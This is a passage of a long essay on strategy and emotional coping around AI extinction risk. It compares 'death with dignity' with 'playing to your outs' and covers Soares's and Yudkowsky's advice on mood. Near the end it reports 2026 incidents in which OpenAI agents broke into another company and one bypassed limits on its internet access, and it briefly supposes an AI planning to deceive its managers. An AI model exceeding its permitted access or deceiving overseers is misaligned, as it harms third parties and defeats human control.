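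Yudkowsky gave an example in the 2021 chat, when somebody asked about stirring up public fear to make all AI projects harder. He thought it might gain three months to two years, but he worried that if a technical miracle then occurred, nobody could run a project to use it, because the public would fear that project too. Another participant doubted that this was anywhere near certain, and thought public opposition had slowed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. They disagreed about how much harm the plan would do in worlds where something else went right, a question people skip when they assume their plan must work.

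### Steps that any plan needs

Ladish raises the same worry about his own slogan, asking whether "playing to your outs" encourages people to condition on comfortable improbabilities. He answers that these differ importantly from "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". Any plan that succeeds will probably need several things to go right, he says, so it is legitimate to pick one and start working on it, even if the others seem unlikely to come together in time.

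This distinction shows when the tempting argument holds. If humanity can't survive without some step, then no plan would work in worlds where that step is impossible, so ignoring those worlds doesn't reduce the chance of survival. Ignoring worlds where a merely convenient assumption is false can reduce it, because humanity might still survive some other way in those worlds.

One convenient assumption in AI safety is that an AI system that behaves well in training will still behave well once it is far more capable than its makers. Someone who plans to rely on ordinary training might defend this assumption by saying that we are doomed if it is false. But humanity might survive even then, because researchers might learn to detect bad aims inside a system, or governments might stop companies from building systems that capable.

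Yudkowsky proposed one candidate for a necessary step in 2021. He wanted somebody to be able to run sizeable machine-learning projects in secret, with staff they could trust. He said this ability should be built immediately, because any world that got a miracle would plausibly need it to take advantage of the miracle. He reasoned that even a miracle would take time to turn into a safe system, and if the work leaked in the meantime, less careful groups could copy the dangerous parts and finish first. Working on this doesn't require anyone to believe that the miracle is coming.

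Even so, Yudkowsky's step is necessary only if he is right about the problem. Karnofsky thinks it plausible that aligning AI systems of roughly human ability will be cheap and easy, and that safe systems could then greatly outnumber dangerous ones. If so, secret projects might not be necessary.

*AI Options, not 'Optimism'*, by the engineer Eric Drexler, makes a much bigger assumption. Drexler argues that superintelligence is coming and "must be steerable, or nothing else matters", so planners can assume steerable superintelligence in every future that matters. He says this is not optimism, because engineers start from a successful result and work backwards to what it requires. In his view, if success requires solutions to problems X, Y and Z, someone working on X may assume that Y and Z have solutions and use those solutions as tools. For example, someone designing software secure against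 a superintelligent attacker may assume that a steerable superintelligence will help prove the software is safe.

Drexler's logic is valid if a steerable superintelligence is the only way to survive. But humanity might also survive by not building one, which the 2025 proposal for an international agreement on superintelligence recommends. His argument assumes this won't happen. Yudkowsky took a similar view in 2021, when he said that Earth was never going to shut down progress in computing. Anyone who thinks a halt is possible has to treat Drexler's premise as a convenient assumption, and a consequential one, because a planner who adopts it has no reason to work on a halt.

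### Drawing the line in practice

Several people who commented on Ladish's essay doubted that readers would maintain his distinction. One preferred Yudkowsky's framing because "playing to your outs" was too easy to misread as assuming that comfortable but improbable things are true, however carefully anyone explained the difference. Another pointed out that people usually make the bad assumption without noticing. For example, they may assume that nobody else has found, or ever will find, an approach they missed, simply because they forget to ask.

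A step is strictly necessary only if that unspoken assumption is true, and hardly anyone can know that it is. It is more practical to ask how much of humanity's chance of survival depends on the step. If 90% of it does, someone who plans as though the step is possible neglects at most a tenth of the worlds where humanity survives, but if only 5% does, they neglect nearly all of them. People will disagree about the percentages, but they can at least see whether many different plans include the step or only their own does.

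Writing the assumptions down also helps. Raemon is more hopeful about researchers who list their foundational assumptions, ask what they would do if those were wrong, and learn from mentors with different views. He offers this as his best guess, not a tested method. Someone with a different plan can also help by saying whether they would need the same step.

Pessimists need the same check, since a gloomy assumption can be convenient too. Karnofsky describes a common view that nothing matters except buying time for a miracle and supporting unexpectedly brilliant people. He suspects this view is self-serving for people who would rather do research than deal with public relations, reputation and regulators.

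## "Playing to your outs": looking for the remaining ways to win

Yudkowsky chose the word "dignity" to keep people working without false hope, but many readers said it made them want to stop. The most prominent comment under the 2022 post opened with an expletive. Its writer did not dispute the odds but objected to the feeling of giving up. They would not fight nearly as hard for dignity as for the future they wanted, which they summed up as a volcano lair with catgirls. If humanity did survive, they did not want to look back and remember having aimed at a good death. They said they would think carefully, make a plan, play rousing anime soundtracks and get to work.

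One person replied by comparing this attitude to that of a man who decides early in life to build a time machine because it would be immensely valuable. As the evidence against it mounts, he keeps going because the stakes seem too high to give up, when he could have switched to something possible, such as flying cars. The person replying thought Yudkowsky was showing people how bad the situation really is, and saw no sense in lying about it to keep up morale. That is a good answer to someone who refuses to look at the odds, but the commenter had looked at them and only wanted a different source of motivation.

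The evidence about which words motivate people is all personal testimony, and it is mixed. One reader said the post helped convince them that nobody had a workable plan and that they should therefore try to solve alignment themselves. Ladish spoke to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan will fail. In the discussion of *How to die with dignity as an enthusiastic amateur*, a commenter wrote that dignity points did not resonate "AT ALL" and that they would sooner count seconds of conscious experience. They doubted that they could influence the far future, so they objected to the goal as much as the word. A colleague of Yudkowsky's who liked both the post and the angry comment advised people to try several attitudes and keep whichever worked for them.

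### Searching for plans and ranking them

Alex Turner, the alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, objected that someone who looks for plans that win will find better ones than someone who looks for dignified plans. By Yudkowsky's definition, the most dignified plan is the one that most improves the odds of survival, so the two searches should mostly find the same plans, but people don't search by applying a definition. In Yudkowsky's example of warning the managers of a fatal AI project, someone who wants to do the dignified thing can stop after sending the warning, because it has already added dignity. Someone who wants to win has to ask why the managers would ignore the warning, and may end up drafting a law that lets an outsider halt the project.

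Even *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, a sympathetic summary of the 2022 post, grants part of this. It likens the move from survival to dignity to "Trying to Try", an older essay in which Yudkowsky criticised people who aim to make a respectable attempt rather than to succeed. It defends the move as less harmful than false optimism, but Turner's alternative doesn't require false optimism either, because a person can look for winning plans while thinking they probably won't find one.

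The best defence of dignity came from a commenter on Ladish's essay, who argued that it helps people choose between plans they already have. If two plans both round to a 0% chance of survival, nobody can tell which is less likely to end in death. People may still be able to tell which is more dignified, and prefer a plan that earns four units of dignity to one that earns three. The commenter called this the crux, and anyone who doubts that people can detect dignity more finely than tiny changes in probability has no reason to adopt the framing. The commenter compared this to a programmer who doesn't know where the bugs are and tidies the code, which fixes no particular bug but makes all of them easier to find.

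This point has some merit. Suppose one AI company lets outsiders repeat its safety tests and another keeps the tests secret. Hardly anyone could say whether the first policy adds 0.01 or 0.03 percentage points to the chance of survival, but most people could say which company is behaving more sanely. That judgement is useful as long as sane behaviour and survival go together. The commenter also saw that they might not, and said that dignity had to mean doing sane things and caring whether we survived, rather than avoiding a fuss or trying not to look strange. In ordinary English the word often does mean avoiding those things, and a person who uses it that way will mark down an embarrassing public campaign however much good it might do.

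Games suggest that a goal short of winning can motivate people. One forum writer gave the example of the "last stand" mode in the video game *Dawn of War II*, where players don't expect to survive forever but still try hard to last longer than last time. The same writer noted that players can see their progress, unlike people working on AI risk, who have to trust that their work is adding dignity.

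Dignity may help people rank plans but do little to help them think of new ones. Ladish's card player analogy mainly addresses the problem of thinking of new plans.

### Outs in a card game

"Playing to your outs" is a term from *Magic: The Gathering*, a card game in which each player brings a deck and normally draws one card a turn. Good players who are far behind work out which cards they could draw, or which cards the opponent might fail to draw, that would still let them win. They then plan for one of those events even if it is unlikely, because limiting the damage usually only delays defeat by a few turns. Eli Rose pointed out the idea to Ladish in a conversation about the 2022 post.

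Suppose a losing player has 40 cards left in the deck and two of them would win the game. The next card is one of those two 5% of the time. If the player can hold out for a second draw, the chance of finding at least one of them is

1 − (38/40 × 37/39) ≈ 9.9%

A move that gives the player one more turn therefore almost doubles the chance of winning, while a move that only makes the defeat less crushing doesn't improve it. The player expects to lose about nine games in ten from this position, but still chooses every move to win the games in which the card comes.

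The same arithmetic shows how the advice can go wrong. Suppose there is time for only one draw, and the player has to commit beforehand. Staking everything on the winning card gives a 5% chance of winning, provided the card really does win. Playing cautiously gives up on the card but wins 3% of the time because the opponent makes a mistake. If the player is only half sure that the card wins, staking everything gives a 2.5% chance and caution is better. The two are equal when the player is 60% sure.

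An opponent's mistake is also an out, but it is easy to overlook because it isn't a card. A player who counts only cards will think the choice is between a 2.5% chance of winning and no chance.

### The same strategy under another name

Ladish assumes for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. He says his strategy is identical to Yudkowsky's and the difference is one of mindset, perhaps only of the name. When he searched the web for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. The phrase made him picture somebody peaceful who was no longer fighting to survive. A Magic player looking for outs is careful and engaged, knows that most ways the game could continue end in defeat, and keeps trying to win until the game is over.

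Humanity doesn't know what its outs are, so he puts looking for them before playing to them. That might mean searching for alignment strategies that could work, finding extremely talented researchers, or finding ways for governments to gain time and calm the race between AI companies. Someone who can't find an out should keep looking instead of seizing on the closest thing to one. A commenter proposed one such search, offering Fields medallists, Nobel laureates and other exceptional people the salaries of sports stars to work on alignment for a year, whether or not they got results. The money might be wasted, but the project would rule out few other options.

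Ladish also wants to keep hope. Yudkowsky had told readers not to focus their emotions on a goal they would probably not reach, but Ladish still does. He enjoys thinking about a glorious future for humanity and says it helps him get up each morning. He sees no conflict between this and looking hard at grim probabilities.

Playing to your outs differs slightly from pursuing dignity if one takes Yudkowsky's unit of dignity, log odds of survival, literally. A commenter suggested that playing to outs fits expected-utility theory, unlike log odds. A card player wants the highest chance of winning, so the objection about gambles that applies to averaging log odds doesn't apply to them.

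Ladish was very confident that thinking in terms of dignity was counterproductive for him, somewhat confident that thinking in terms of outs was useful to people like him, and not very confident that other people should switch from dignity to outs.

### Nobody has seen the whole deck

Joe Collman commented that Ladish's essay badly understated the difference between Magic and the real world. Magic players know their outs, but people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe may be wrong that something is an out, and may have thought of only a small share of the outs that exist. Collman suggested that anyone who adopts the framing should first imagine somebody screaming "YOU DO NOT KNOW ALL YOUR OUTS" at them until they have fully absorbed it. He guessed that Yudkowsky preferred "dignity" because it suggests caution.

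A second player of such games went further, writing that it can be very hard to know what your outs are even in a game only slightly more complicated than Magic. If one of your outs is that the next few turns will go better than you fear, they argued, nearly every way of playing to your outs is worse than simply making good moves. They concluded that if the advice really means learning more about the state of the game, its advocates should drop the slogan.

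The possibility of being wrong matters most to the most pessimistic people. Suppose someone puts humanity's chance of survival at 0.1%, but allows a 2% chance that they have misjudged the situation and the true figure is 20%. The second case adds 0.4 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, and the first adds about 0.1. Four fifths of humanity's chance then comes from the case where this person was too pessimistic. Holden Karnofsky describes one such case in *Success without dignity*. He argues that aligned AI systems of roughly human ability would probably transform the world so much that almost any outcome would be possible. The pessimist shouldn't assume that Karnofsky is right, but has a strong reason not to wreck ordinary safety work for a long shot.

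Ladish agreed that finding outs is very hard, but said that increasing dignity is no easier. He expected that in most worlds where humanity wins, some people will have found outs and played to them. He didn't know of any himself, and was working on things that an out might require. Another commenter said the real trouble was that humanity has no outs at all if Yudkowsky is right, and that people keep mistaking their plans for outs. Ladish accepted that people make this mistake, but worried more that Yudkowsky's way of talking would discourage them from trying to make good plans.

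The two sides disagreed about whether the field was shorter on plans or on caution. Each side's only evidence was the people it happened to know. In 2022 the shortage of plans was easier to see, since even the people behind the two slogans could not name a plan they expected to work.

### What an out may cost

In most games any win is better than any loss, so a losing player can sacrifice anything. A commenter on Ladish's essay pointed out that this is false in life, where an out has to do enough good to justify the harm it causes. Their example was a drastic step that improves humanity's chance of survival by either 2% or 0.02%. With 8.3 billion people alive, the first improvement would save 166 million lives in expectation and the second about 1.7 million. If the step caused an economic collapse that killed five million people, it would be worth taking in the first case and a disaster in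 the second. Someone whose only rule is to play their best out would take it in both cases, and a desperate person would have trouble telling 2% from 0.02%.

Ladish had partly anticipated this, writing that most crazy or violent plans are really dumb and unlikely to work, and that playing to your outs doesn't justify carrying out bad plans. The commenter thought this missed the question, because even if most such plans are bad, when every plan has a tiny chance of working, the one with the highest chance might still be a crazy one. Ladish was frustrated that people expected such warnings at all, and compared it to having to add "don't murder anyone" to an essay about standing up to bullies. He conceded that dignity was the better frame for telling people not to act unethically. He also took some comfort in thinking that people inclined to rash and destructive plans tend to carry them out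 badly, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did. This is not much comfort, since the cult's 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

A simple rule can provide some of the guidance that the slogan lacks. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* says that if an action is far outside the normal range and looks bad to a lot of people, it is probably bad. A commenter on Ladish's essay offered a similar rule, "Don't get too clever", and warned that psychological warfare against OpenAI would backfire. The commenter considered it safer to promote alignment research, persuade friends and volunteer. Such rules will sometimes exclude a good idea that merely looks strange, but they don't require anyone to estimate a tiny probability under stress.

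### A hundred players

A Magic player makes every decision alone, but many people work on AI risk. One commenter on Ladish's essay imagined a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership, and expected them to do many random things that often worked against each other. Some might try to frighten the public away from AI while others quietly built a project meant to make it safe.

Small amounts of interference add up quickly. Suppose 20 groups each pursue an out worth 0.1 percentage points, and each group's work takes 0.004 points off every other group's out. Each out then loses 0.076 points and ends up worth 0.024. Together the 20 groups add 0.48 points, slightly less than the 0.5 that five groups would have added without interference. No group would notice the problem it was causing, because the harm it does to any one of the others is tiny.

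Ladish's reply to this commenter dealt with over-optimistic plans but not with coordination. Yudkowsky's approach handles coordination somewhat better. Another commenter described the work Yudkowsky favours as safety research that doesn't fail if its assumptions turn out false, so that enough of it will be ready if an unexpected opportunity appears. Such work rarely interferes with what others are doing. But it can't replace a shared plan when the outs depend on each other, as they do if governments must gain time before researchers can use it.

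### Taking turns with the two attitudes

Some readers saw a use for both "dignity" and "outs". One thought that "play to your outs" would not have met Yudkowsky's aims, which included making people face a grim reality so that they would be less tempted to break ethical rules or quietly assume good news. But they expected that people who had already taken that in would often do better work by thinking about outs from day to day. They had gone through their own period of mourning in October 2017 and believed it was important, but they did not want to stay in that mood hour by hour while working.

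Another reader strongly preferred "dignity" to "playing to your outs", arguing that if survival depends on a surprise at the last moment, it will help if the key people are not panicking for the first time when it comes. People who adopt the more cheerful phrase while the danger is still easy to ignore may be unprepared when they can't ignore it any longer. The reader admitted to knowing basically nothing about psychology, and the worry doesn't apply to someone who has already mourned and then gone back to looking for outs.

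### What happened after 2022

In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky was pessimistic about warnings. He wrote that fear doesn't suddenly make people more reasonable, and he imagined managers hearing that their AI might be planning to deceive them and going ahead anyway. He decided to speak plainly regardless, because years of trying not to panic people hadn't worked and he thought there were no plans left for a panic to disrupt. He also guessed that if humanity survives, it will be partly because people talked about the danger.

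In March 2023, soon after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, he wrote an article for *TIME* that went much further. In the passages quoted in *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, he argued that six months would not be enough. Getting from the first notion of AI to the systems of that day had taken more than 60 years, and making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take at least half as long. The article came up at a White House press briefing. The person who shared the clip on the Effective Altruism Forum compared it to *Don't Look Up*, a satirical film in which politicians refuse to take a comet seriously.

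Early in 2024, MIRI's chief executive explained that the organisation had changed course during 2023. Its first objective was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, and policy and communication would probably take priority over research. This was because MIRI had lost still more hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because its attempts to reach the public had gone moderately well. The wider response had been much better than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article was *TIME*'s most visited page for a week, and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum on AI by asking those present for their p(doom), which MIRI would not have predicted at the start of the year.

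The chief executive still thought that policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to. A Magic player looking for outs reasons the same way. Ladish had named governance that buys time as a place to look for outs in April 2022, when MIRI had more hope in alignment research. But MIRI learned that this out was worth trying largely because Yudkowsky had spoken plainly when he expected little from it. The episode gives some support to both attitudes, but it is only one case, and nobody knows whether the out will work.

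One MIRI staff member disagreed with its strategy, arguing that research was the organisation's greater advantage in the longer run, and that persuading decision-makers at AI companies was a better bet than hoping for strong regulation within one to three years. An outside reader expected MIRI to gain little political influence while discouraging people from technical work. MIRI kept its strategy, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

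In 2022, a commenter on Ladish's essay listed several possible outs, including that a fairly capable AI might do dangerous and very public damage shortly before anybody built a more powerful one, leaving a "tiny sliver of a chance" to rein in research. Something a little like this happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed about the pace and promised to match Anthropic on evaluators, ANI reported. Employees had been raising the alarm too. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could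 kill all humans.

Later in September OpenAI said it would pause training and much other work on its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the decision to an agent that had bypassed the limits on its internet access. Unlike Yudkowsky's imaginary managers, who carried on after their warning, OpenAI's managers stopped, at least for a time. This comparison is somewhat generous to OpenAI, because it is much easier to act on an agent that has visibly broken the rules than on the ambiguous signs of deception Yudkowsky had in mind. Still, he would have been wrong to predict in 2022 that nobody with power over an AI project would listen.

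The effect of this on the odds of survival is harder to judge. An event should raise the estimated chance of survival only if it is more likely in worlds where humanity survives than in worlds where it doesn't. Suppose someone put that chance at 1% and thought the leading companies were three times as likely to call for a slowdown in a world that survives as in one that doesn't. The calls would raise their estimate to 2.9%, a gain of about 1.6 bits. But the incidents that came before the calls are evidence too. If they are half as likely in a world that survives, the estimate ends up at only 1.5%. Both ratios are invented for illustration. Someone who thinks early, frightening incidents are useful would count them as evidence for survival too.

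The calls also fall far short of the halt that MIRI wants. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat. The Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, and the accord that he and six technology executives signed on 29 September is voluntary and not legally binding. That month the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither promised to stop building more powerful systems.

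## Separating mood from the odds

Anyone who followed AI news in September 2026 had reason to revise their p(doom) several times, up after each incident and perhaps down after each promise to slow down. If their mood had changed with each revision, they would have had an exhausting month and probably got less done. Soares argues in *Replacing Guilt* that mood shouldn't follow the odds in this way. A person can believe the world is in terrible danger, badly want to change that, and still have a pleasant afternoon.

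### A gauge with twelve settings

Soares worried that his earlier posts, on drawing resolve from how dark the world is, had left readers picturing him with a permanently set jaw. He blamed stories such as films about a kidnapped child, in which the detective grows grimmer as the danger grows and rests only when the child is safe. He says many people think they have to live this way and try to keep an inner "grim-o-meter" in line with the state of the world. They get a little grimmer when they hear that they might fail a class, and again at news of an earthquake in Nepal. Some feel guilty if they can't stay grim about the earthquake for long enough.

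Soares first points out that mood, as a gauge, has only about seven settings, or twelve on a good day. Roughly 60 million people die every year. If twelve settings covered those deaths evenly, each would represent five million, and an earthquake that killed 9,000 people would move the gauge by about a five-hundredth of a setting. A gauge sensitive enough to register the earthquake would be stuck at maximum for life. Soares also rejects setting the scale by the normal ups and downs of human affairs, because a person's mood would then swing with distant events that hardly affect their day, such as a fall in Chinese demand.

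He would keep the gauge of grimness but set it only by one's own situation. Grimness helps people buckle down, so it should rise when their work gets harder and fall when they have a chance to rest. He recommends mixing determination with playfulness, curiosity, calm and plenty of dark humour.

The gauge's limited range is less of a problem for AI doom than for the world's suffering as a whole, since a probability between 0 and 100% fits on a twelve-point scale. But a pessimist who set the gauge by that probability would have it near the top every day, and the reading would not help them decide whether to work late on a particular evening.

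### Arriving fresh in a bad place

In an exercise for people who take bad news as a blow, Soares describes a ten-sided die that pays you $1 million on nine faces and costs you $10,000 on the tenth. The bet is worth $899,000 on average, so you take it, and you lose. You might feel sick or angry, and part of you might resist accepting what happened.

In a second bet, someone puts you to sleep, makes ten identical copies of you and sends them to ten planets. Nine wake in blue rooms, a million dollars richer, and one wakes in a red room, $10,000 poorer. If you wake and see red walls, Soares thinks you might simply nod and conclude that you are the copy in the red room. Since he regards the two bets as more or less the same, he advises treating all bad news the same way, as information about where you are.

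He then asks readers to imagine that they have landed in a part of the universe where things are going badly. They would look around, help where they could and try to have a good time, rather than throw a fit about a past they had only just inherited. One commenter compared this to chess, where the best move depends only on the current position.

The exercise suits regret better than dread, because nobody can change the past. The person in the red room has already lost and knows how much, while someone who fears AI doom doesn't yet know the outcome. Some of the calm in the red room may also come from knowing that nine other copies really are rich. Soares responds by imagining a die whose ten results all happen, in separate branches of a multiverse, but a reader who doubts that such branches exist can't take comfort in them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's December 2025 essay took only a little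 comfort from the idea that some branches might survive, because it didn't make them worry less about their friends and family dying.

### Looking at the worst once

Soares advises people to picture the outcome they fear in detail, without excusing it or inventing a story about how they would cope, until they can accept that it is possible. He thinks an outcome too frightening to consider distorts every decision, as if it had infinite weight. Once people have faced it, they may still give it great weight, but they can compare it with other things. "If you need to panic, panic once and get it over with," he writes. Otherwise, he thinks, the fear returns each time the outcome comes slightly closer.

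He did this at 18, when he was holding back from ambitious plans for fear of ending up old, bitter and poor. Years later, a conversation with powerful people left him jumpy, because he thought it had a small chance of dramatically affecting humanity's future. A friend asked whether he had ever come to terms with the possibility of setting off a chain of events that ended the world. He hadn't, but he repeated the exercise for these larger stakes and says he is now harder to shake. He adds that exposure to such conversations would probably have had the same effect in time.

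Soares warns that the exercise may not be possible for everyone. He encouraged another friend, who was changing careers without a safety net and having panic attacks about failing, to try it. The friend couldn't do it, but changed careers successfully anyway. Soares's own success with the exercise and his friend's failure to do it are weak grounds for asking people who panic about an outcome to picture it.

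### The argument in steps

Soares doesn't set out his reasoning about grimness as a formal argument, but it comes close to this:

1. Feelings exist to guide action.
2. Grimness about something a person can't change guides no action.
3. So the person should let that grimness go.

The first premise covers only part of what people care about in a feeling. *Rational feelings*, a LessWrong post, points out that a feeling in itself is neither rational nor irrational. One can treat it as a behaviour and ask whether it helps, or as a statement and ask whether it is true. Soares asks whether it helps. Grief is a hard case for him, because a widow's grief can't bring anyone back, yet few people would call it a malfunction. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay said that a widow who finds she isn't sad shouldn't feel bad about it. Both judgements can be right if people are free to grieve but not obliged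 to. A safer version of the premise is that usefulness is one good reason to keep a feeling or drop it.

As for the second premise, people can affect whether AI doom happens, so strong feelings about it might guide action. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that anger, moral outrage and a sense of betrayal push people to rally others against a threat, and that effective altruists try too hard to avoid these feelings. The writer conceded that they also encourage tribalism and violence and hinder objective analysis.

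Even a useful feeling needn't last. Suppose news leads a researcher to raise her estimate of doom from 90% to 95%. If the news also makes a different project more promising, an hour of alarm may help her notice. If it doesn't, her work stays the same, and a month of extra gloom adds nothing. Grimness doesn't help once it has stopped changing what a person does, which is probably the case for most of the grimness felt by people who already work on AI risk.

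Even if a feeling is useless, that isn't enough reason to try to get rid of it, because doing so may be difficult or impossible. People might also lose their concern along with the feeling. A LessWrong commenter warned that people who suppress feeling bad about bad things will eventually stop caring whether those things happen.

### Feelings that fit the facts

In *Feeling Rational* (April 2007), an essay from the Sequences, Yudkowsky judged feelings by the beliefs they rest on. He argued that being rational doesn't mean suppressing emotion, since he could find no theorem of probability that required him to look expressionless. But if a hot iron is approaching your face and you are calm because you think it is cool, your calm is a mistake, and so is fear of a cool iron that you think is hot. *Feeling (instrumentally) Rational* accepts his defence of emotion but disputes his claim that a feeling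 is exactly as rational as the belief it rests on.

Yudkowsky's test rules out calm that depends on a false belief, but it doesn't specify how afraid a person with true beliefs has to be. Soares's pleasant afternoon passes the test because he knows the iron is hot.

Some people want mood to match the odds more closely than this, and think cheerfulness is out of place when extinction is probable. They can argue that someone who never feels the danger may forget it when choosing a job or voting. Matching the two may also bring comfort, as one commenter guessed it does for Yudkowsky. The commenter finds similar comfort in calming emotions down. But no human feeling can be in proportion to the deaths of 8.3 billion people, so a feeling can only match by being the right kind. Someone who has grieved over the prospect for one evening has had that kind of feeling, and it is hard to see why accuracy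 would require them to grieve every evening.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, commented on the 2022 post that detaching the grim-o-meter and trying to feel emotions that match reality are each good advice for some people in some contexts. He saw a risk in taking either too far, especially for someone who doesn't know the other is an option.

### Yudkowsky's methods of sanity

Journalists sometimes ask Yudkowsky how he copes with the end of the world. He usually says that he strongly dislikes drama and remembers that it's not about him. In December 2025, he gave a longer answer in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, at the request of Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon.

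He begins, like Soares, with stories. He considers going mad as the world ends a cliché, and he wouldn't write an intelligent character that way, so he chooses not to act that way himself. He made a similar choice at about nine, when he decided that being a clever child would not turn him into Raistlin Majere, the brilliant wizard who grows more sinister over the *Dragonlance* novels. He thinks many journalists want him to play a tortured soul because that role is easy to write about.

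Yudkowsky also refuses to make himself the subject of the story. Years before deep learning, he met somebody who expected to build artificial general intelligence and, after talking to him, began to agonise about having almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky rolled his eyes, less at the overconfidence than at the person's new way of being the centre of attention. He takes the same view of Robert Oppenheimer, who told President Truman of his remorse over the atomic bomb and left Truman furious. Yudkowsky reviewed his own early mistakes about AI and changed how he thought, but made no great show of regret.

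His other method is to decide to stay sane, which he explains with a trick he occasionally uses to get out of bed. He says his mind holds an image of what he is about to do, which feels like a prediction but works as a plan. He replaces the image of staying in bed with one of getting up, and a few seconds later his body does it. He doesn't try to convince himself that he is likely to get up. In the same way, he refuses to include in this plan any image of himself doing something stupid or dramatic as the end approaches. He warns that people who keep telling themselves it would be natural to go insane under stress may be instructing themselves to do so.

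This sounds a little like believing something because the belief is useful, but he is careful to distinguish the two. When a commenter suggested expecting not to go insane, and thinking and acting accordingly, he replied that this too confused a belief with a plan: "Beliefs are for being true. Use them for nothing else."

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that people can decide not to suffer. Touching a hot stove hurts no matter what a person predicts, and he thinks some suffering may be equally direct. He hasn't looked for a way to switch off that kind of suffering and doubts that looking for one would end well. He also says that a person whose brain is short of a neurotransmitter may need medication. But he calls doing crazy things because the world is ending a "skill issue", meaning a problem one can hope to solve, and he doesn't blame people who haven't solved it.

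He doubts that others can copy the methods because they depend on mental moves he has practised until he hardly notices them. He especially worries about readers who can't find the plan-like image in their own minds and settle for something else. He advises anyone who doesn't see an elephant not to search the room for something that could be one.

His readers reported mixed results. One found the descriptions clear and thought all three methods seemed teachable. Another could use the motor trick for little more than twitches and small movements, and found it harder the more they resisted the action. A third couldn't do the trick but got out of bed anyway. Another reader had once asked a friend with anorexia, whose original reason for it no longer applied, whether she had considered not being anorexic. She thought about it and two weeks later thanked them for helping to cure her. The reader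 expected such advice to be profoundly unhelpful to more than 95% of people in her position.

### What readers objected to

Kaj Sotala, a regular contributor to LessWrong, said that avoiding madness isn't enough because people also need to know what a sane response would be. Someone whose sense of meaning depends on leaving a mark on the world won't know what to do if the world may not survive. One reply suggested "Stay still, die quietly" as a base plan, saying it was already better than going crazy and that people could replace it as soon as they thought of something better. That answers Sotala's point logically, but hardly anyone would find it enough to live by.

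Another commenter thought Yudkowsky's contempt for journalists might protect his stability by keeping out unwelcome information. Some journalists may ask how he copes because they expect to need the answer themselves. Yudkowsky replied that he would take the question very differently if it came from a journalist who had started to worry, and that he thought he could usually tell when one had.

It is also unclear how much Yudkowsky's methods helped him stay sane. One reader observed that many people with a very high p(doom) stay nearly perfectly calm, and that people facing their own deaths usually don't go insane either. The reader had done no research on this, but if it is right, Yudkowsky might have stayed sane without any method. Another reader described a trope in which a writer believes he has near-perfect control over his feelings until a harder test proves him wrong. Nobody knows yet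 whether Yudkowsky's calm would survive much worse news.

Several readers said the advice didn't address their problem. One, who was anxious without being dramatic, had slept badly after reading *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, until a girlfriend suggested that the book might be the reason. The reader stopped reading it at bedtime and slept better. Another thought Yudkowsky's methods suited stupid and dramatic behaviour better than anxiety, depression or passive despair. Yudkowsky agreed that how to feel less awful was an "incredibly different question" and didn't consider himself much of an expert on it. Becoming less reluctant to spend money had helped him. He had also begun a romantic relationship on the assumption that everyone might soon be dead, so he did more fun things and worried less about preserving the relationship, which became much stronger.

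### Denial, numbness and a lower estimate

Suppose a researcher who puts the risk of doom at 90% spends Saturday at a picnic. If she enjoys it, still says 90% when a friend asks her the odds, and on Monday works on whatever seems most useful at those odds, she has detached her mood from them. If she refuses to discuss the subject, or plans her life as if the danger were unreal, she is in denial. If she says 40% because it is a nice day, she has lowered her estimate without evidence. If she says 90% but doesn't care, and doesn't enjoy the picnic either, she is numb.

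Ruby, the LessWrong team member, draws similar lines in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025). He considers making one's beliefs truer and changing reality the only fully legitimate ways to change a painful emotion. He rejects making one's beliefs less true, and also turning attention away in ways that make one worse at dealing with the problem. He thinks some shifts of attention are probably fine. He approves of gratitude journaling, which adds good things to a person's thoughts without removing the bad ones, and disapproves of drugs and addictive video games. By this standard, the picnic is acceptable as long as Monday's work still gets done.

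Ruby sets a stricter standard than Soares for how much time to spend facing doom. He calls himself a "Looker" and would rather spend too much time on it than too little, even though it will hurt him, because nearly everyone on Earth spends too little. Soares would ask what the extra hurt was for, and Ruby's best answer is a guess that it might help the planet.

Ruby notices that moods can also raise estimates of the danger. Depression seems to make all predictions gloomier, and he feels drawn to maximum pessimism, partly because uncertainty is hard to bear and partly because bad news hurts less when one has no hope left to lose. Keeping mood and odds apart therefore protects the estimate as well as the person, because neither a cheerful day nor a bad month would change how likely survival looks.

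A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum distinguishes epistemic optimism from narrative optimism. People practise epistemic optimism when they respond to bad news by changing their beliefs about the world, for example by deciding that animals aren't conscious or that AI risk can't be real. People practise narrative optimism when they keep their beliefs but change what they compare the world with. The writer imagines a "bar of contentment", above which things feel like success and below which they feel like failure. Someone who lowers the bar might be grateful for living better than ancient kings did, without changing their beliefs about poverty or extinction. This isn't optimism in the usual sense, because it involves no expectation that things will go well. The writer doesn't want the bar low all the time, because sharing some suffering can reconnect people with their values.

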